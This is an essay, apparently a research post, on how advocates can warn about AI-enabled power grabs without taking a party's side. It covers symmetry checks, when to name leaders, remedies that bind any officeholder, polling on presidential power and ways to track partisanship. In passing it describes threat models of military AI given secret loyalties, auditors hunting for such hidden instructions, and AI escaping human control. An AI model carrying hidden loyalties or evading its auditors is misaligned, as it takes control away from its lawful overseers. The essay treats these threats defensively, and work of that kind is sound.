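Nobody can rerun the past decade to see who is right, but the reader's argument is more convincing about companies than about presidents. A party that distrusts technology companies may be glad to regulate them, and where it controls a state government it can do so without the other side's votes. In Congress, a majority in one chamber is enough to hold hearings and demand documents. But the double standard Graham and Svolik describe suggests that the same party would do a poor job of restraining its own president. Advocates inside the party would have to criticise their most powerful ally when their criticism mattered most.

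Different organisations could each work with one party, while the researchers stay independent of both. That way, a lifelong progressive wouldn't have to pretend to be a conservative. But this works only if the two sides want compatible rules, and outsiders may judge the whole field by its best-known partisan.

### When balance misleads

Even-handed language can give a false picture. Suppose the evidence suggested a 10% chance that Party A's leader would attempt a power grab and a 2% chance that Party B's would. The sentence "leaders of either party might attempt a power grab" would be true, but a reader could easily conclude that the risks were similar, which would make it harder to decide which leader to watch. Defenders of climate science made a similar complaint about reporters who gave sceptics equal time.

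Advocates also mislead people about where the greater danger lies if they agree with Torges that it comes from heads of government but talk mostly about companies because that message appeals to both parties.

This is a good objection to neutrality but not to being nonpartisan. A group that opposes unlawful orders from any president is applying one standard, even if it criticises one party more often because that party's presidents give more of them. Its critics will still call it partisan, and it will probably lose some of their trust. Whether that loss is worth it depends on how good the evidence is. The group should describe a documented order plainly, but a guess about a leader's character is a poor reason to lose half the audience, because partisans on both sides can easily make such guesses.

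A video tested by Voelkel and colleagues shows that a politically charged example can both help and backfire. The video described countries where democracy had collapsed and ended with scenes of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points, the second-largest effect in the study, but raised support for political violence by 2.3 points, mostly because of the most conservative Republicans. The researchers suggest that these viewers may have been reacting to the Capitol footage, since many Republicans regard the riot as a legitimate protest, but they did not test the video without that footage.

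### Conflicts that nobody can avoid

Some laws will cause a partisan fight no matter how carefully advocates behave. Climate policy threatened rich industries, and strong AI rules would threaten the plans of rich companies and the president's freedom to act. If the parties split over AI anyway, advocates who have kept their distance from both may face opposition from one without firm support from the other.

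But a fight over interests doesn't have to follow party lines. Both AI super PAC networks have supported candidates from each party. Another reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split about evenly on climate action, and suggests that AI might divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

Any president is a natural opponent of limits on presidential power, so such limits may divide the governing party from the opposition. This is less of a problem than a permanent split between left and right, because the parties swap places. Democrats and Republicans have already switched positions on the deficit as they gained and lost power. Advocates can get a party's leaders to commit publicly to limits while they are out of power, then hold them to that commitment when they return. The leaders may break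 their promise, but doing so would at least embarrass them.

### When agreement commits nobody

Americans have long agreed about democracy in general. But in Graham and Svolik's study, many people voted for candidates with undemocratic positions, even though most had correctly identified those positions as undemocratic when asked one to three weeks before voting. Signatures on a declaration against concentrated power could be just as poor a guide to how the signers will act. Advocates who spend years keeping a coalition of signers together may avoid every proposal that would test the signers' commitment.

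Agreement is more useful when it commits particular people to something specific. In 2020 the two candidates for governor of Utah appeared together in an advertisement and promised to accept the result of their election. Voelkel and colleagues found that watching it reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and for political violence by 2.0. Voters could tell whether the promise was kept, and both men made it before they knew who would win. Party leaders could make a similar commitment on AI by agreeing before an election that no president may give a military AI system secret instructions, and that inspectors from both parties may check for them.

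### When each approach makes sense

Whether to stay out of party conflict depends partly on timing. For example, pursuing a safeguard on party lines might make it more likely to pass but less likely to survive the next change of government.

| Route | Chance of passing | Chance of surviving if passed | Chance of being in force after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Both parties | 20% | 80% | 16% |

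If the danger comes before the change of government, the party route is much better. If it comes afterwards, the two routes are about equal, so a joint law's durability does not automatically make it worth waiting for. But if the party that passed the law also holds the presidency, the law restrains only that party's own leader in the years when it is most secure.

Working through one party therefore makes most sense for rules about companies, especially in states that one party controls, and for subsidies or institutions that would have lasting effects. It also makes sense when the other party has refused every version of a proposal, because there is little cooperation left to lose. It has little chance of limiting an American president until a party holds the White House and enough of the Senate and is willing to restrain its own leader, so advocates of such limits need supporters in both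 parties now.

Being nonpartisan is worthwhile in most of these cases, because a researcher can still support a particular bill or criticise a particular order. Neutrality between actors is justified only when the evidence suggests they are about equally dangerous, or is too weak to rank them. Silence can be reasonable for a few weeks while two senators negotiate in private, as long as other people remain free to speak. Silence is hardest to justify once a leader starts removing the limits on his own power, because waiting may leave nobody able to object.

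## How researchers can warn of power grabs without taking a side

A researcher who wants both parties to listen has to decide how to open a warning, whom to name and what remedy to propose. There is no randomised test of warnings about AI-enabled power grabs, so she has to rely on research on other subjects. Good experiments support some of the resulting advice, but some is little more than common sense.

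### Describe the capability before the person

A warning should start with what an AI system can do and which check on its use is missing. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, followed this order in an interview with 80,000 Hours, first describing what the AI could do and later explaining which human checks it would remove. He named Hugo Chávez, a socialist in Venezuela, and Viktor Orbán, a right-wing nationalist in Hungary, as elected leaders who had removed the checks on their own power. Listeners on either side would probably recognise at least one of them as a danger.

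The best evidence for discussing the office before the person comes from a survey that wasn't about AI. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say it would be ‘too risky’ to give presidents* (2025) reports a poll from the start of Donald Trump's second term. Respondents had to choose whether many problems could be dealt with better if the president didn't have to worry so much about Congress or the courts, or whether more presidential power would be too risky. Pew's questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) shows that 2,557 people answered about "U.S. presidents" and a separate 2,529 answered about Trump, so the comparison is much like an experiment on wording.

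| Too risky to give more power to | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 89% | 66% | 23 points |
| Donald Trump | 90% | at most 41% | at least 49 points |

Naming Trump made almost no difference among Democrats but lowered wariness among Republicans by at least 25 points, far more than chance could explain in samples of this size. But some of the Republicans who were wary of "U.S. presidents" may have been thinking of the next Democrat. They might not support a limit that applied to Trump, so some people who agree with a warning that leaves out his name may oppose a law based on it.

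Researchers can invent the culprits in their scenarios. In one by 80,000 Hours, executives of a made-up company, Apex AI, win seats on a government council and gradually take control of its decisions through the AI systems it relies on. A president tries to block the company's merger and fails. Someone who read only this story might conclude that the danger comes from companies, so a researcher should write at least two more in which the same missing check lets a president take control, with a president from a different party in each.

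The exception is when the evidence points mainly to one kind of culprit. Giving three scenarios equal length can suggest that they are equally likely, which is the false-balance problem again. A researcher who thinks presidents are the greater danger should therefore say so alongside the scenarios.

### The symmetry check

Before publishing a claim, a researcher can ask whether she would make it in the same words if the people it concerns belonged to the other party. To check, she can swap the names and parties in a copy of the draft, leave the conduct unchanged and reread it. If the swapped version seems unfair, she needs milder words or better evidence. A colleague who votes for the other party will probably notice more problems than she does.

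Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a similar habit in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is good support for swapping the names instead of just resolving to be fair, although the participants were not drafting political warnings.

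Partisans' views of presidential power need such a check, because they shifted when the presidency changed hands. In January 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 72% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that giving presidents more power was too risky. A year later, under Trump, 89% said so. Among Republicans, the share fell from more than three-quarters to 66%. The overall share rose only slightly, from 74% to 78%.

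Belief in secret plots also shifts when national power changes hands. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, found that when Republicans gained power, they became less likely to believe in such plots and Democrats became more likely to. Republicans still believed in them more overall. A warning about AI with secret loyalties may therefore gain listeners in a party that has just lost office, and a researcher who shares that party's suspicions may mistake its approval for evidence that the warning is correct.

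Researchers can easily cheat when they ask themselves whether they would give the same warning about a president from the other party. If the previous president did something comparable, checking what the researchers wrote at the time is a harder test to cheat on.

The check is whether a draft applies the same standards to both parties, so its conclusions about them can differ. If only one party's leader has given an unlawful order, a draft that criticises only him can pass. Delaying an urgent warning until there is a matching case on the other side would be a mistake, and exaggerating a minor case to provide one would be worse.

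### When to name someone

Researchers should name a real person when they have good evidence of what that person did and have already published a standard that covers it. Such a standard might object to anyone who:

- orders a military AI system to take instructions from outside the chain of command
- gives a government AI system secret instructions that favour a party
- dismisses inspectors because they were looking for secret loyalties
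- uses a company's strongest models without leaving records that colleagues can see.

Critics will say that the researcher made up the rule to catch one president, and the researcher can answer them by using a standard from before the election. The researcher can then describe the act and quote the line it breaks, without guessing at motives. Readers can check whether the president gave an order, but usually not whether the president is plotting something.

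The reasoning is sound, but nobody seems to have tested whether a published standard makes criticism more believable to the other party. Graham and Svolik's finding that voters are lenient toward their own side suggests a standard will not persuade most partisans. It may still influence judges, journalists and the few undecided legislators.

Sometimes a person will do something dangerous that the standard does not cover. The researcher should then admit the omission, explain the danger and add a rule that applies to everyone from then on. An AI system that is secretly loyal to someone is harder to deal with, because a competent plotter would leave few documents as evidence. Researchers who have no evidence about the person can still report that a check is missing, for example that a company has refused to let outsiders test a model it sells to the army.

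### Remedies that bind every officeholder

Forethought proposes several measures that would restrict whoever held the relevant position. It proposes rules against partisan government AI and against one person commanding enough military AI for a coup. It also proposes that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider and that companies have security that works even against their own senior executives. A researcher can check whether a proposal applies regardless of who is in power by listing whom it would restrict today, whom it would restrict if the other party won, and who would enforce it in each case.

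The case for remedies like these is fairly strong, because dislike of a remedy can spread to the warning attached to it. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups also preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some of the conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. A researcher can tell them that a rule about who may give orders to a drone doesn't make the drone less capable, as long as she also admits that getting a second person's approval could take time.

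Forethought's rule against one person commanding too much needs careful drafting, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. A law that took command away from him could fail in court. Requiring a second official to confirm certain orders, or requiring AI systems to refuse illegal ones, might have a better chance of being upheld.

A later starting date can also make a rule fairer. Since Trump cannot be elected again, a rule that took effect in January 2029 would bind a president whom neither party can yet identify. That puts legislators a little closer to the veil of ignorance that Forethought recommends. But the delay would leave the present administration unrestricted for two years, so it is the wrong choice if a president is already giving dangerous orders. Congress may then need a narrower bill that cancels a specific order, even though that bill would clearly target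 one president.

### "Power grab" or "power concentration"

80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and says "power grabs" seems "spicier" than "power concentration". This is plausible, since a grab implies a culprit, but it is a judgement not based on any experiment. Research on climate labels gives little reason to expect the choice of term to have a large effect.

"Power concentration" is a more accurate term than "power grab" for much of the subject. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that a small elite could gain extreme power with no coup and no dramatic end to democracy. A campaign that talked only about power grabs would miss that possibility.

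"Concentrated power" is a milder label than "power grab," but it has political associations too. Americans often hear the phrase in arguments over monopolies and billionaires, so some conservatives may take it for a complaint about wealth. Politicians in both parties already accuse each other of power grabs. It isn't obvious which phrase sounds more partisan, but an experiment could settle it.

For now, researchers should choose the term that fits the facts. "Power concentration" suits a general talk or the title of a research programme. If a president uses AI to stay in office after losing an election, that is a power grab, and calling it a concentration of power would hide that somebody did it.

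### Whether warnings give power-seekers ideas

80,000 Hours also warns that publicity could backfire. It might provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, or show them how a small group could get it. It might even lead people to try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. The organisation therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed accounts of how a plot would work.

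Whether publicity does more harm than good depends on how much it helps each side. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the chance of success is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that others stop it | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Warning about a capability and a missing check | 1.2% | 65% | 0.42% |
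| Warning that also explains a method in detail | 1.5% | 60% | 0.60% |

The general warning is worth publishing here even though it makes an attempt more likely. It would still be worth publishing until it made attempts 43% more common (0.50 / 0.35 = 1.43). The detailed version does more harm than good because the method helps the plotter more than it helps anyone else.

There is no public evidence that any leader has taken ideas from this research, and heads of state already know that obedient soldiers are useful. The basic argument has been public since at least 2025. Practical detail, such as how to hide a secret loyalty from a particular test, might still help a plotter. Researchers who find a weakness like that can first tell the people who can fix it and publish the details later or not at all, as computer security researchers often do.

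Researchers need to give some specifics, because auditors have to know what an AI's secret loyalty might look like before they can search for one. If someone is already carrying out a plan, they know the method, so publishing it mostly helps the people trying to stop them.

One reason not to exaggerate is that it could set off a scramble for power. A researcher who says that every AI company is preparing to seize power, without evidence about any of them, gives each company a reason to fear the rest.

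### Co-authors and early briefings

Researchers should find a co-author from the other party before the argument is settled, because someone who joins at the end can only add their name to it. They should also give the same briefing on the same day to staff from both parties and to journalists from conservative and liberal outlets, ideally before any politician has taken up the subject.

Jacobson and colleagues credit academics with helping to keep early AI bills bipartisan, and the Nunn-Lugar programme followed briefings for senators of both parties. Both are case studies, so something else may explain the success. The messenger experiments are stronger evidence that who speaks can matter, but their results were mixed and none tested a jointly written report.

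Researchers can also be surprising validators themselves. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recommend this in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* to people in the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study future catastrophes. When people publicly agree with the other camp on something, colleagues who privately agree learn that they are not alone. A progressive researcher could likewise publicly agree with a conservative's objection to a licensing agency, if she finds it convincing.

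A co-author may want to soften a sentence about his own party's leader. He was invited to catch unfair wording, so the sentence should change if it is unfair. But if it reports a documented act that the argument depends on, it should stay, even if he withdraws. A researcher who cannot find a co-author from the other party should still publish, and keep looking.

### Endorsements, donations and second causes

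People who write warnings about power grabs should not endorse candidates. The experiments on *Nature*'s endorsement and on scientists' tweets are among the strongest evidence for any advice here, since they directly measured a loss of trust and found little gain in return. The case against donating rests on inference. Federal campaigns have to report the names of people who give more than $200, and critics already count what AI companies' employees give to each party. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 elections at $72.3 million, so many people have a motive to look up who paid for what. A researcher who has donated in the past can disclose it. Giving equal sums to both parties would probably look like buying influence.

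*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* extends this caution to opinions. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and rules on computing power, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. It proposes that AI safety organisations be formally nonpartisan, that people in more public roles keep their other causes more private, and that the movement cultivate champions on the left and the right.

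The essay's advice is stronger than the history it cites in support. It blames climate activists for taking up one left-wing cause after another and so confirming Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a broader left-wing agenda. That may be true, but cues from party leaders explain more of the partisan split over climate, and studies of the split did not measure the effect of activists' other causes. The experiment with scientists' tweets supports the advice much better because it shows how much a political post hurts a scientist's standing with readers on the other side.

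Each unrelated opinion that someone posts alongside a warning drives away somebody who might have listened, without helping the main cause. The essay's author makes this point in reply to a reader who objects that Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, posts about all sorts of subjects and still leaves no doubt that he thinks climate change threatens civilisation. The objection is a fair reply to the essay's story of the astronomer who posts about zoning, since people can care about two things, but Stallman's example doesn't solve the problem of lost listeners.

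Another commenter notes that many people in AI safety think their causes share a root. This makes it harder to stay nonpartisan about concentrated power than about most AI risks, because the parties already fight over the independence of courts, the use of troops at home, surveillance and the conduct of elections, all of which affect whether somebody could seize a country. A researcher can ask whether her opinion on a subject would change the safeguard she is proposing. Someone working on military AI needs a view on when soldiers may be sent into American cities, but she doesn't need to tell the public what she thinks about abortion.

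The essay would allow endorsements related to AI safety, but that exception seems too broad for researchers. Even though *Nature* could have argued that science policy was its business, its endorsement made Trump's supporters trust it less. A campaign group that exists to win elections might reasonably accept that loss of trust, as long as it is separate from the people who publish the evidence.

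But staying silent on these other disputes is a lot to ask of someone whose own rights are at stake in one of them, and a field that demanded it of everyone would lose good people. An engineer with no public role has little reason to stay silent.

### A warning revised in three steps

Suppose a president called Reed, who belongs to Party A, has signed a public order about an army AI system. A researcher drafts this warning:

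> President Reed is building a robot army that answers only to him, and his billionaire friends are getting rich from it. He is planning a power grab. Vote his party out in November, before it is too late.

The first revision replaces Reed's supposed plan with a capability and a missing check.

> The army has an AI system that can direct 5,000 drones without human pilots. Nobody outside the army has tested whether the system would refuse an illegal order.

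The researcher has no evidence of what Reed is planning, and the line about billionaires could draw readers into an older argument. This version no longer has a villain, so Party B's supporters are less likely to share it or give money because of it, and readers can no longer tell from it why the matter is urgent.

The second revision adds the people who could misuse the system.

A president of either party could use it against opponents, and so could a general or an executive at the company that updates the software.

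Now a supporter of Reed has a reason to care, since the next president may come from Party B. The sentence also passes the symmetry check. But it doesn't indicate who is most likely to misuse the system, so if the researcher thinks it is the current president, her warning is less informative.

The third revision puts back what Reed actually did, and changes the remedy.

> In May, President Reed ordered the army to let White House aides instruct the system, bypassing its commanders. We published a standard last year that rules this out for any president. Congress should require every instruction to pass through the chain of command and let inspectors from both parties check the records.

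The researcher names Reed again because the order is public and an earlier standard covers it. The Pew result suggests that some of his supporters will stop reading at his name, but by then they will have read about the drones. In a briefing for Party A's legislators, the researcher could write "the May order" instead, since they will know who signed it.

The complete warning is almost three times as long as the first draft and much harder to use as a slogan. It also no longer includes the call to vote. If Reed vetoes the bill and his party protects him, an election may be the only remedy left, and the researcher will have left other people to argue for it.

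### When one party adopts the message

Democrats have begun to take up warnings about AI. In September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reported that Democratic strategists saw the backlash against technology companies as ideal for their party, but that its leaders seemed reluctant. By late November the reluctance was fading. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes Senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen demanding action after reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be released safely. Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible candidate for president in 2028, set out his own plan for AI rules. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described the party as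 preparing to act on AI when it takes over Congress.

These politicians were mainly talking about AI that escapes human control, not about people who use it to seize power. But the two warnings often come from the same researchers, and voters may not distinguish between them.

Researchers would be foolish to turn down Democrats' help or to criticise the party just to look balanced. They can support a particular bill without praising the party behind it, and correct its sponsors if they overstate the evidence. When researchers brief Democrats, they should offer Republicans the same briefing that week and suggest a part of the bill that a Republican could sponsor or amend. When a Democratic-led committee plans a hearing, researchers can suggest witnesses whom Republicans trust to its staff.

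Republican voices matter most at this point. The climate research suggests that support from Democratic leaders made Republican voters more sceptical. But Trump's enthusiasm for nuclear power has not put Democrats off so far, perhaps because they also hear support for it from their own side. This one comparison is modest evidence, but it makes an interview with Josh Hawley or Marsha Blackburn a better use of a researcher's time than a tenth interview with a Democrat. However, if Republican leaders have refused every version of a safeguard and the danger is close, it is better to pass what one party will support than to wait.

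### When an opponent calls the warning partisan

Critics who call research on AI partisan sometimes have a point. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacked a survey on AI by Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the survey "a Democratic Party messaging document" and says that its last slide identified which rhetoric about AI most "increases support for Democrats". That slide made the accusation easy to make, whatever the quality of the others. Researchers who want both parties to trust a poll should not use it to find messages that win votes, or hire a firm that will.

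A researcher who faces such an accusation should first find out whether it is true. A colleague from the accuser's party can run the symmetry check on the disputed passage. If the wording was unfair, the researcher should correct it publicly and keep the part that is still accurate. If the wording was fair, she can disclose her funding, publish her full questionnaire and the dated standard, and point to a case where she criticised the other side for the same thing. If she has no such case, she should explain why. It may be a good enough reason that the other side's president hasn't done the same thing.

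One reply to a charge of partisanship is usually enough. In an experiment by Nyhan and his colleagues, sceptical opinion pieces eliminated the benefit of accurate climate reporting, but stories about the parties' dispute did not. This suggests answering attacks on the facts in detail and spending less effort on attacks on motives, though it was a single study on a different subject. If the charge comes from a senator whose vote is needed to pass the bill, researchers should also seek a private meeting.

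### What to track

A field this small could track a few simple measures to notice early if its warnings are becoming partisan. The most obvious is the gap between the parties in the share of people who say the government has done too little to regulate AI, which has a baseline of 22 to 24 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). If about 450 people from each party answer each survey, chance alone could move the gap by about 8 points between surveys, or somewhat less because Annenberg interviews mostly the same people.

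Opinion can be partisan even when a poll shows only a small gap between the parties. In Pew Research Center's surveys on confidence in the government to regulate AI, the parties swapped places as opinion followed the change of president, so the gap must have been close to zero at some point. Pollsters should therefore report each party's figure as well as the difference.

No pollster yet asks regularly about power grabs. One useful question would be whether a military AI system should obey a president who bypasses the chain of command. Half the sample would read "a president" and the other half would read the current president's name. How much the name widens the gap between the parties would roughly measure how far the issue has become a question about that person. In Pew's survey on presidential power, the name widened the gap by at least 26 points.

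An easier measure is the share of sponsors who come from the less represented party, which a researcher can record for each bill on who may direct government AI. Nine Democrats and one Republican would give 10%, and an even split would give 50%. For bills that limit the president, the number of sponsors from his own party matters most. But sponsor counts can hide disagreement about what the bills should require, so researchers also need to record the provisions separately. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found more than 100 state bills on companion chatbots, with strong interest from both parties, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to have strict age checks and parental oversight.

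News coverage may give the earliest warning that the issue is becoming partisan, because voters get most of their cues from it. Each month, someone could take the same number of stories from conservative, liberal and local outlets and record the party of every politician quoted and which side they took. Headlines count too, because some readers might never open the article. After the September assembly in Washington, the left-leaning New Republic named a figure from each side in its headline, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026).

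These numbers are only useful if somebody acts on them, and it is easier to agree on a threshold for acting before anyone has a bad result to explain away. For instance, if Republicans made up less than a quarter of the politicians quoted in favour of limits for two months in a row, a Republican co-author could write the next article and give the next round of interviews.
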